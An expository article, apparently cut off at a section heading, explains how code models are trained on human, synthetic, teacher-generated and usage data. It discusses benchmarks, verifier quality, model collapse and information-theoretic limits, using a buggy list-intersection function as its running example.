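# AI-generated training data and user feedback in the progress of code models

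## How code models are trained and where their data comes from

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or edits programs, either alone or as an agent that runs tools such as a shell or a test suite. The first widely used code models learned from programs that people had written and posted online. Developers have since added synthetic code, which consists of programs, programming tasks or tests that a model wrote, and usage data, which records what users asked, what the model answered and what users did next. It is not obvious what a new model can learn from programs that an earlier model wrote, or whether having more users leads to a better model sooner.

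A small case makes the problem concrete. A developer asks for a function that returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. The model writes this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The developer accepts the suggestion, then sees that the last line is wrong. A Python set keeps no order, so turning the sorted list back into a set can undo the sorting. The developer changes the line to `return shared` and publishes the file on GitHub. (The bug is a real one. ChatGPT made it on a benchmark problem.)

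The parts of this record differ in how useful they could be for training the next model. The request is evidence of what people want written. The model could already write the function, so it's unclear what training on it would add. The acceptance suggests that the code looked useful, although it was still wrong. The changed line is the only code here that the model did not write, and it shows exactly where the model failed. The published file contains a correct function but doesn't show who wrote which line.

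### The stages of training

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a few characters) in huge amounts of text. For code, the text is mostly files from public repositories. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early case, OpenAI's Codex. The researchers collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million GitHub repositories, removed files that looked auto-generated or malformed, and kept 159 GB. They then trained GPT models, already trained on general text, on 100 billion tokens from these files. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of small programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

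Developers then train the model further on selected data, a stage now often called midtraining. The prediction task stays the same. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) documents the recipe NVIDIA used for two of its models. In a run of 500 billion tokens, about 41% came from pull requests (proposed changes to a repository and the discussion around them) and 20% from whole repositories. Commit histories and build logs made up small shares. Another 20% repeated pre-training data so that the model would retain what it had already learned. Agent traces, which are step-by-step records of a model reading files, running commands and making edits, made up 10%.

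That tenth accounted for most of the gain from midtraining. In a shorter comparison on the smaller model, Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned three versions identically and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports. The version without midtraining scored 59.7%, the version midtrained without traces scored 60.5%, and the version midtrained on the full blend scored 63.5%. These are gaps of a few points on one model, and the traces look more like the test than repositories do, so some of the gain may come from early practice in the format. The result still explains why developers want such traces. However, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a code model from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues for using the smallest amount of synthetic data that makes common tasks reliable, because heavy use can narrow the variety of a model's responses.

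In fine-tuning, the next stage, the model learns from examples that each pair a request with a good response. Chen and colleagues ran a simple version with Codex, whose score rose from 28.8% to 37.7% after extra training on standalone functions known to be correct. Today the examples often come from models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of public instruction data, human-written prompts and instructions generated by stronger models. For agents, an example can be an entire working session. To train *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a small model for agent work, its developers had several agents attempt the same repository task and kept only the sessions whose final change passed both the tests for the bug and the tests for the surrounding code.

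In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the code model attempts a task without an example answer to imitate. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored well. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at fixing a bug and three pass the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.375. In a common form of the method, training raises the probability of each passing attempt with weight 0.625 (1 minus the average) and lowers that of each failing attempt with weight 0.375. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is one reason to select tasks by difficulty. The Qwen team dropped tasks that were too easy for its model, along with failures that were mostly noise.

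The data for this stage is therefore tasks with a way to score them. The Qwen team made about 800,000 such tasks by planting bugs in working repositories, keeping a bug only if existing tests failed with it and passed once the change was undone. Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, aims for realism instead. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it runs reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its own product, with the same tools that the deployed model has. Companies can also use a user's response as a reward if they find a sensible way to turn it into a number.

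### Four sources, and where the example belongs

Four sources feed these stages, and they differ in who produced the material and who can get hold of it.

Human-written code is the oldest source and still makes up most of the data for pre-training and midtraining. Developers can also train a model on code from a teacher model, usually a stronger one, which is called distillation. Qwen3-Coder-Next, for instance, learned from agent sessions that the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct had produced. A model can also learn from its own attempts, which a developer may filter or score first, as in reinforcement learning. Usage data records what users requested, accepted, edited and complained about.

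The `common` function can fall under any of these headings. If the company that made the model trains it further on the original four lines, they are the model's own code. If another company trains a weaker model on those same lines, they are teacher code. The replacement line is human-written. The request, the acceptance and the edit are usage data, and they sit with the company whose product made the suggestion. (The newsletter post Interconnects' *Code* raised this possibility early on: if GitHub Copilot can see what a user changes after an insertion, it has a rough signal about errors.)

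A model wrote most of the published file and a person wrote one line, but anyone who scrapes GitHub will probably classify it as human code. Filters for auto-generated files like those Chen and colleagues used, which check features such as line length, are unlikely to remove it. "Human-written code" is therefore an increasingly imprecise label for recently collected data, and synthetic code can enter a training set without anyone choosing to include it.

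### How researchers measure improvement

Most experiments on training data report pass@1, the share of benchmark problems that a model solves with one attempt each. Solving means passing all of the problem's tests. Because a single attempt is partly luck, researchers often draw many samples and average. Chen and colleagues gave the general formula. Draw n programs for a problem and count the c that pass. The estimated chance that at least one of k attempts would pass is

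pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average of this over all problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so 34 correct programs out of 200 give a pass@1 of 0.17.

A code model can solve many more problems with many attempts than with one. Three of the sample problems that Chen and colleagues printed had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt, so pass@1, the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is about 0.36. With 100 attempts each, the first two are almost certain to be solved and the third has a 39% chance, which makes pass@100 about 0.80. Codex solved 28.8% of the full benchmark with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. A model can evidently write correct programs for many problems it usually fails, and someone who can recognise those programs can collect them and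 train on them.

The benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand so that solutions would not already be on GitHub. Each problem gives the opening of a function and a description, and the model writes the rest. Problem 58 asks for the `common` function above. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that ChatGPT's faulty version passed the original tests. One of those tests compares [5, 3, 2, 8] with [3, 2]. The result should be [2, 3], and the set happens to come out in that order. Liu and colleagues added a test in which both lists are [6, 8, 1]. On this test, the faulty version returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8], because the standard Python interpreter stores small integers in a small set by their remainder after division by 8, and 8 comes first with remainder 0.

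HumanEval+ adds such tests throughout the benchmark. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write some difficult inputs, altered these automatically to make many more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764. Scores fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts, and some rankings changed. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the expanded set. Developers who select generated programs for training because they pass a few weak tests will likewise keep some incorrect ones.

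MBPP+ likewise checks each program much more thoroughly than the older MBPP. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes the original MBPP as 974 short tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) includes MBPP+ among its benchmarks.

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are now too easy to separate strong models. In the Qwen team's own results, three of its models scored 86.6%, 86.7% and 89.0% on EvalPlus, the suite that includes HumanEval+, and 58.9%, 44.9% and 51.8%, in the same order, on LiveCodeBench. The model with the lowest EvalPlus score had the highest LiveCodeBench score by 7.1 percentage points. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are still useful for comparing small models before and after a change in their training data, which is how many studies of synthetic code use them.

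*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming contest problems and records the date of each. It began with 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. Testers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data, which rules out memorised solutions. This mattered for a DeepSeek model, which did much worse on LeetCode problems released after August 2023 than on earlier ones. Jain and colleagues also found that a group of models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench, so there is reason to be suspicious when a study of synthetic fine-tuning data reports a gain on HumanEval alone. Older problems stop being a safe test as models are trained on more recent data. Qwen3-Coder-Next's pre-training data runs to 30 September 2025, so a contest problem from 2024 may have been in that data.

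*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark closer to a programmer's job, with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories, each built from a reported issue and the change that fixed it. The model gets the issue and the repository from before the fix. Its change must make failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. In one task from Django, a web framework, a username check accepts names that end in a line break, and the fix replaces the closing `$` in the check's regular expression with `\Z`. The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software developers checked by hand, and the leading score on it had reached 80.9% by early 2026.

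By then SWE-bench Verified had stopped working as a measure of the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct fixes or check for things the issue never mentions. Models had also seen the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the Django task when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Memorised answers matter less in comparisons like the NVIDIA one, where the same model is trained with and without one ingredient, than in rankings of rival models, because the copies share whatever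 they memorised in pre-training.

None of these benchmarks looks much like everyday use of a coding product. Cursor reports that the median task in its internal benchmark, drawn from its engineers' own sessions, requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart. Cursor's task descriptions are also shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. Cursor has an interest in a test on which its own model does well, and outsiders can't check an internal benchmark, but the difference in size is large. If usage data mainly helps with large, vaguely described tasks, public benchmarks could miss much of the benefit.

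### Why developers look beyond human code

Human-written code is plentiful, but its quality is uneven and good material for specific purposes is scarce. *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (Chen, Arthur and colleagues, 2024) notes that hiring people to write examples is expensive, that human code carries the errors and habits of programmers at every skill level, that it may contain private information, and that there is little of it for less popular languages. Filtering reduces the supply further. NVIDIA's team took pull requests only from repositories with at least ten stars and dropped broken or oversized changes, which left 12.1 million. Its 500-billion-token training run went through nearly all of its repositories, pull requests, commit histories and logs once, so a run twice as long on the same mix of data would have to repeat them.

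There is a more specific shortage of records of how programmers work. A repository shows the finished code. Commit histories and pull requests show some of the steps that led to it, which is why Singhal and colleagues include them, but they leave out what the programmer saw, such as the failing test, the error message, or the log that pointed to the cause. Agents spend much of their time on this kind of output, and ordinary pre-training data contains almost no examples of an agent at work. Model developers can have models generate those sessions or record them as people use a product. With `common`, the programmer corrected the last line before publishing, so the GitHub history begins with the correct function, and only the product's log contains both the wrong line and the correction.

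## What it means for generated code to add information

The model that wrote `common` appears to have nothing to learn from its own four lines. A general argument extends that doubt to all synthetic code:

1. A model's output depends only on its training data and on chance.
2. Processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source.
3. A successor can learn from generated code only the information that the code contains about the source.

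If this argument is right, a successor model cannot learn anything new from generated code. The "source" here is whatever determines whether a program is correct, such as the rules of a language, the behaviour of a library or what the user wants.

Step 2 is a theorem, the data processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training. Let X be the source, D the training data and Z the trained model. The mutual information I(X;D) is the average number of bits by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. If training uses nothing related to X apart from D, then

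I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D).

The proof counts the information that D and Z together contain about X in two ways:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z).

Training produces Z from D and random numbers, so Z adds no information about X for someone who already has D. This means I(X;Z|D) = 0, where the bar means "given", and therefore I(X;Z) = I(X;D) − I(X;D|Z). The subtracted term is never negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;D). By the same reasoning, if a model Z_t's output is the only training data for the next version, Z_{t+1}, then I(X;Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X;Z_t).

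Random variation in generated code doesn't add information either. Suppose a library function either raises an error or returns `None` when a key is missing, and the training data doesn't show which. The model gives each behaviour a 50% probability, so it lacks one bit of information. It writes ten programs that use the function, and seven happen to assume an error. A successor that copies this 70/30 split has changed its prediction without any evidence. If the two behaviours are equally likely, its average surprise on learning the answer rises from 1 bit to 1.13. A thousand programs would keep the split closer to even, but they wouldn't show what the function does.

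Since the inequality is beyond dispute, a reply has to go after step 1 or step 3.

### Opening a sealed model

Step 1 is true of a code model that trains only on its own programs and has no other contact with the world. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, its successor would be a copy of it. If samples are limited, some rare programs never appear in the training set and the successor loses them, which is the usual explanation of model collapse.

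Now give the model a compiler and keep only the programs that compile. For Python this mostly means a syntax check, which catches a missing bracket but accepts the faulty version of `common`. The check is crude, but its rule does not come from the model. Li and colleagues call anything of this kind an external signal, S. Training now uses D and S together, so the limit becomes

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D).

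The last term is what the signal adds beyond the data. Step 1 is now false because the programs that reach the successor depend on the compiler as well as on the data and chance.

A test suite adds more because it shows both what a program does when run and, through the expected answer, what it should do. In the test that `common` failed, the run gives [8, 1, 6] and the expected answer is [1, 6, 8]. If a person wrote the expected answer, that person's understanding of the task enters the training data, but if the sealed model wrote it, only the result of the run comes from outside. A model that overlooks the words "without repeats" can write a program that keeps repeats and a test that expects them, and the program will pass.

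A model can also be given files from human repositories as seeds and asked to write a task or a variation based on each. A file that is new to the model may contain a library call, a data format or a kind of bug that was absent from its training data. The code written around the file still comes from the model. If the file was already in the training data, it adds no information by the measure above, but it still changes what the model writes about. Without seeds, a model will mostly produce common kinds of program, and a file that uses an obscure library leads it to write less common ones.

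*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) examines how far outside material has to reach to prevent collapse. It represents models and data sources as points in a graph, with an arrow wherever one learns from another. In one graph, a model learns from a stable source and also from a second model that trains only on itself. Both models collapse, meaning their error becomes much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. Learning from a stable source is therefore not always enough to prevent collapse. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators, so the result is only a warning for code models.

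The last addition is a stronger teacher model. The inequality limits the information in the teacher's programs to what the teacher's own data and signals contained, but that may be far more than the student had. Even if all three steps of the sceptical argument are true of the teacher, the student can still learn something that is new to the student. The argument depends on the unstated assumption that the successor starts with everything the generator had.

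A teacher model can also pass on traits that nobody meant to include. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes work on "subliminal learning", in which researchers gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A student trained on that data acquired the preference, even after filtering. This happened only when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

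### Filtering as reweighting

A compiler or test suite affects training by changing how often each program appears in the data. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, express this in a formula that covers any filter. For a task x, the model writes program c with probability p(c|x), and the check accepts it with probability r(x,c). The chance that the model writes c and the check accepts it is the product of the two. Dividing by the overall chance of acceptance, Z(x), gives the distribution of accepted programs:

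q(c|x) = p(c|x) r(x,c) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of p(c′|x) r(x,c′) over all programs c′.

(This Z is a probability and has nothing to do with the model Z above.)

Suppose a model writes a correct loop for some task 15% of the time, a correct one-line solution 5% of the time and wrong programs otherwise. A perfect verifier accepts only the correct programs, so the fraction accepted is Z = 0.2. The loop makes up 0.15/0.2 = 75% of accepted programs and the one-liner 25%. Each is five times as frequent as before, but the ratio between them is still three to one. A correct program that the model never writes has p = 0 before filtering and q = 0 afterwards, because filtering cannot add programs.

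The standard measure of how far q has moved from p is the average of log2(q/p) over accepted programs. With a perfect verifier, q/p is 1/Z for every accepted program, where Z is the success rate, so a 20% success rate gives log2(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits. This measures how much correction the accepted programs can provide on this task. It does not measure how much of that correction the successor model will learn, or whether what it learns will transfer to other tasks.

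Rejected programs also carry information. At this success rate, each rejection carries log2(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits, and the model produces an average of four rejections per acceptance, for a total of 1.29 bits. Fine-tuning only on accepted programs discards this information, whereas reinforcement learning uses it.

By this formula, even an independent check has little effect when most candidates already pass it. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on its own programs, keeping only those that compiled, 89.8% of the candidates in the fifth round passed, so the shift was log2(1/0.898), or about 0.16 bits. Many of the programs that compiled may still have done the wrong thing.

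It also shows when a self-check is useless. If a model has the same probability κ of accepting each program it is likely to write, then q = pκ/κ = p, and the filter changes nothing, whether κ is 1 or 0.01. Song and colleagues prove that training is then identical to training without a filter. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge model on its own verdicts, without outside criteria, and it accepted fewer and fewer of a fixed set of responses until it rejected nearly all of them.

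Li and colleagues count a frozen judge as an external signal because its standard doesn't change. But a frozen copy of the original model learned only from the same training data, so it can preserve information that later versions would lose, but it can't add any. Independence isn't always an advantage either, since self-checks sometimes gave better final results than the compile check in experiments by Song and colleagues.

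### When tests pass wrong programs

Real test suites are imperfect. Suppose one accepts every correct program and also 10% of wrong ones. If a model's success rate on a task is 20%, the suite accepts 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 28% of all attempts, and 0.20/0.28 = 71% of the accepted programs are correct. On a harder task with a success rate of 5%, it accepts 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 14.5% of attempts, and only 34% of those are correct.

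The suite is ten times as likely to pass a correct program as a wrong one, so passing multiplies the odds that a program is correct by ten. Odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, but odds of 1 to 19 (a 5% success rate) become only 10 to 19. At that success rate, the suite would have to pass no more than about 0.6% of wrong programs for 90% of accepted programs to be correct.

The same formula gives the shift in bits for the faulty suite:

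| Success rate per attempt | Shift with a perfect verifier | Correct share when 10% of wrong programs pass | Shift with that faulty verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 91% | 0.56 bits |
| 20% | 2.32 bits | 71% | 0.89 bits |
| 5% | 4.32 bits | 34% | 0.61 bits |
| 0.5% | 7.64 bits | 5% | 0.10 bits |

As successes become rarer, the benefit grows with a perfect verifier, but with the faulty one it rises at first and then almost disappears. The last row uses the success rate of the hardest sample problem that Chen and colleagues printed for Codex. Weak tests do the most damage on such hard problems, where a developer would most like the model to improve.

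The calculation treats the 10% as an average, but real errors cluster. The original tests for `common` passed the faulty version every time, so more attempts would only have produced more passing copies of the same bug. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction for noise in general, between random errors, which tend to cancel out over many training updates, and systematic ones, which accumulate. Rejecting correct programs at random only means that more attempts are needed, but if a test suite always rejects one valid approach, the successor will learn to avoid that approach.

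*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested filters of varying quality on an arithmetic task. A model trained on 10 million unchecked examples did worse than the model that generated them, even though the generator had learned from only one-fiftieth as many. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook its generator when filter quality reached about 0.6, on a scale from 0.5 (random selection) to 1 (perfect selection), so even a mediocre filter was enough on this task. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses linear regression mathematically and finds no single threshold. Whether filtering helps in the short run depends on the number of synthetic examples and on the verifier's strictness and bias. This second result seems the safer guide for code, because the quality of tests varies widely between tasks.

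### What a learner with limited compute can gain

The account so far treats the compiler as a source of outside information, but Python's interpreter is open source. A model whose training data included the interpreter's code had, in principle, all the information it needed to work out whether any program compiles and what it prints. The compiler's result then follows from D, and I(X;S|D) is zero. By this measure, a model learns nothing from running a program, which is hard to believe.

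Mutual information assumes an observer who can carry out any computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages contain the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, because unlimited computation would reveal them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the cipher until someone decrypts them.

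Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise at Y that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can reach without X. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If it doesn't, processing X can raise the V-information.

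When a Python set is built from a list of three small integers with different remainders after division by 8, for example, the list determines the order in which they come out. But to a model that can't work out remainders without writing them down, all six orders are equally likely, so the list gives it 0 bits about the order. If the remainder is written next to each number, the model only has to sort them, and its uncertainty falls from log2(6) = 2.58 bits to zero. Someone with unlimited compute would learn nothing from the annotation.

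Xu and colleagues present this kind of gain as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) seems to describe it better, as processing that makes existing information more usable without creating any. The theorem still holds, but step 3 of the sceptical argument fails. If a model works through a long calculation or runs a program, and writes down the result, its successor can learn to use a fact that was previously impractical to obtain.

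V-information has a gap of its own, because it limits what a predictor may do but ignores the work of finding a good one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put a single limit T on training and prediction together. For a given set of data, they look for the program P that runs within this limit and minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average bits needed to describe the data using P).

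The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that a learner with a given amount of compute can extract. The other term measures what still looks random to that learner. A configuration file full of random API keys is almost entirely random. Highly repetitive code has little structure or randomness, while an algorithm's inner workings have a lot of structure.

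The area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss is a rough estimate of epiplexity. If the loss falls steadily from 3 bits per token to 1 over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. If it falls steadily from 3 to 0 within the first thousand tokens, the data was easy and the area is only 1,500 bits. If it stays at 3, the area is zero.

Finzi and colleagues measured this on data from cellular automata, rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1 according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the outcome. The models quickly learned all there was to learn from rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly as they picked up more structure. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation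 to run. A simple program can evidently generate data that models can learn a great deal from, but the same amount of computation can also produce noise or trivia, so the compute used to generate synthetic code doesn't show how valuable that code is.

AlphaZero fits both replies to the sceptical argument. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, and reached superhuman play. In Li and colleagues' account, the rules are an external signal that determines which moves led to wins. But the rules fit on a page and the trained system is large, so nearly all of what it learned must have come from working out the rules' consequences. A compiler's role for generated code is much like that of the rules in chess.

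Data that is harder to predict can teach a model more. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written in two ways, with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first makes the data harder to predict, because the model has to infer the moves from the final position. This order also had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it did as well on chess puzzles and better at judging which side was ahead. But Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness on any particular task, so a developer can't use it to determine which synthetic programs will raise a coding score.

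If form matters this much, even the sealed model might gain something. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to building one in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. They had small base models generate text from only the marker that begins a document, with no checks on quality, and trained each model on about 5 million tokens of its own output. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved modestly on HumanEval, while training on the same amount of ordinary public text made it steadily worse. LLaMA-3.2-1B got substantially worse at HumanEval with either kind of text. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that such training works only by bringing out abilities the model gained in pre-training.

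A model's score can rise without new information. Suppose a model writes the correct program 40% of the time and three different wrong ones 20% of the time each. If training leads it to settle on its most common answer, its success rate on that problem rises from 40% to 100%. If the most common answer is wrong, the rate falls to zero. This can't fully explain the Qwen result, because the gain also appeared when the researchers sampled text at a setting that makes a model's choices more varied. They did not measure what made the text suit one model and not the other. The gains were small, and on a set of mathematics problems the largest one faded as training went on. A developer who used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training would be reintroducing an outside signal.

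### New facts, better selection and easier form

Generated code can therefore help a successor in three ways, which call for different evidence.

A new fact is something the successor could not have worked out from its earlier data, however much compute it had, such as how a company's private library behaves or what a particular user wants. Such facts come from people, seeds, teachers or contact with the system in question. They can also come in through a filter. In the library example, the model gave even odds that a missing key raises an error. Running code written for each case and keeping the version that works supplies the missing bit of information.

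Better selection raises the share of good programs among those the model already writes. The correction to `common` is probably an example, since a model that wrote `return list(set(shared))` would surely write `return shared` on some other attempt. Pass@k roughly indicates how much selection can help. For Codex on HumanEval, a perfect filter on 100 attempts per problem would have found correct programs for about 70% of the problems.

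Generated code can put what the data already implied into an easier form, such as a worked-out result, an explanation or a rearrangement. A note in a code file explaining that Python sets keep no order would be an example, at least for a model that had read Python's documentation.

A single training set usually mixes all of these, but experimenters can partly separate them. They can train a second copy of the model on unfiltered output from the same generator. If it improves just as much, the filter wasn't responsible for the gain. They can also train a copy on the human seeds alone, to see whether the generated text added anything. Reporting pass@100 along with pass@1 helps too. If pass@1 rises and pass@100 stays the same, the model has most likely become more reliable on problems it could already solve. A rise in both is harder to interpret, because new facts and easier form can each let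 the model solve problems it used to fail every time.

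## Code written or rewritten by a stronger model

Developers have three main ways to train a student on a stronger model's code. In plain distillation, a teacher model solves existing tasks and the student trains on the solutions. In generation from seeds, the teacher invents new tasks around pieces of human code and solves those. In rewriting, the teacher edits human code and the student trains on the edited version. (Seeding and rewriting are also distillation in a broad sense, because the student still learns from another model's output.)

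The file that the developer published in the opening example could go through any of these. It contains the corrected function:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return shared
```

Plain distillation needs only the developer's original request. The teacher writes its own function, and the developer's code is used, if at all, only to check the teacher's answer.

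For seeding, a program cuts out a line or two of human-written code, such as the line that intersects the two sets, and the teacher writes a problem inspired by it. The problem might be to find customers who ordered in both January and February and list them by the date of their first order. The teacher also writes the solution, so the human-written code influences only the topic.

A rewritten version might look like this:

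```python
def common_elements(first: list[int], second: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    """Return the values found in both lists, sorted, without repeats."""
    return sorted(set(first) & set(second))

assert common_elements([6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1]) == [1, 6, 8]
```

The method is still the developer's, but the types, description and test are new. The function also has a new name, so any program that calls `common` will fail.

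### From textbooks to rewritten repositories

Microsoft's phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, was an early sign that such data could work. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained it on 6 billion tokens of web data selected for "textbook quality" and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval problems, far more than the largest Codex model, which had 12 billion parameters.

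In 2023, researchers began using existing code snippets as seeds to vary what the teacher model writes. *Magicoder* (2023) took 1 to 15 consecutive lines from each of 80,000 open-source files, half of them in Python, and had a teacher write a problem and a solution around each snippet. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) studied code in pre-training, including synthetic code that had passed checks. Researchers have since increased the amount of synthetic code from 1 billion tokens to hundreds of billions, mostly by starting from existing files.

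Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, measured how much rewriting training data helps beyond filtering it. They took 41 million Python files and dropped those that didn't compile or scored badly with a style checker, leaving 24.1 million. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then rewrote these twice, once to follow Google's style guide and once to make each file self-contained and its algorithm efficient. To test each step, the researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 billion tokens each, 16% of them code, and varied only the code between copies.

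The style filter raised scores on HumanEval and HumanEval+ by a little over 1 point. The style rewrite added 7 to 9 points, and the second rewrite added another 5 to 6. A model trained on the final data scored 17.0 points higher on HumanEval than one trained on the same number of tokens from Stack-Edu, a collection of human-written code selected for educational value.

For the same number of training tokens, however, the rewritten data takes more compute. By the usual approximation, training takes 6 operations per parameter per token and running a model takes 2. Each training run therefore took about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. It used about 8 billion tokens of code, and writing that much with a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes 1.1 × 10²¹ operations. If both rewrites read about as much as they wrote, rewriting and training together took nearly three times as much compute as training alone. A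 fair comparison for a single model would therefore train on the human code for nearly three times as long. The extra compute per model is much smaller for a developer who trains many models on the same rewritten files.

### Five kinds of rewriting at IBM

*CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) extends the approach to 15 languages and five kinds of data. Its main teacher is gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

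- CodeEnhance rewrites files of middling quality and adds tests, documentation and error handling.
- CodeQA turns files into problems in the format of coding benchmarks. Running the solutions eliminates about 28% of them.
- CodeDev writes requests that a developer might make about a file, such as to debug it or port it to another language, and answers them.
- CodeDialogue extends these exchanges into conversations of 3.6 rounds on average.
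- CodeTrace adds instructions that report a program's state, runs the program and records the reports.

A trace of `common` with two copies of [6, 8, 1] would show `shared` as [8, 1, 6] before the sort and [1, 6, 8] after it. The teacher only prepares the run, and the interpreter produces the values, so they are right even where the teacher would have predicted them wrongly.

Gupta and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on 12 trillion tokens. They trained copies of it on another 100 billion tokens each, varying only the data mixture. DevEval, one of their own benchmarks, measures how often a model's answer to a developer's request beats one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judged by gpt-oss-20b.

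| Additional training data | HumanEval | MBPP | DevEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human code | 28.7% | 58.7% | 0% |
| CodeEnhance only | 40.9% | 5.6% | 0.07% |
| Half human code, half CodeEnhance | 30.5% | 60.3% | 0.03% |
| Mixture of the synthetic kinds | 40.2% | 38.6% | 6.50% |
| Same kinds with 20% human code | 40.2% | 52.9% | 5.46% |

Much of the collapse on MBPP comes from naming conventions. Some of its problems require functions with unconventional names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. A model trained on tidied code writes `is_power_of_two` instead, and the test then calls a function that doesn't exist. Ignoring a name that the user asked for is still a fault, and mixing human code into the training data reduces it.

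Gupta and colleagues later fine-tuned two versions on the same 5 million Python tasks. The version with synthetic pre-training data now led on MBPP as well, scoring 63.2% against 57.4%. On LiveCodeBench, it led by 6.3 points with one attempt and 4.6 points with ten. The lead with ten attempts suggests that the synthetic data did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve, although a hundred attempts would be a stronger test.

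IBM Research's *IBM open sources CodeAlchemy, a massive synthetic dataset of high-quality code* claims that 100 billion tokens of synthetic code did better than 600 billion tokens of real code. That claim goes further than the results. The 600 billion tokens were 120 billion repeated five times. Training on the synthetic mixture gave a higher score on HumanEval (40.2% to 31.1%), but training on real code gave a higher score on MBPP (52.9% to 38.6%).

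### A larger rewriter is not always better

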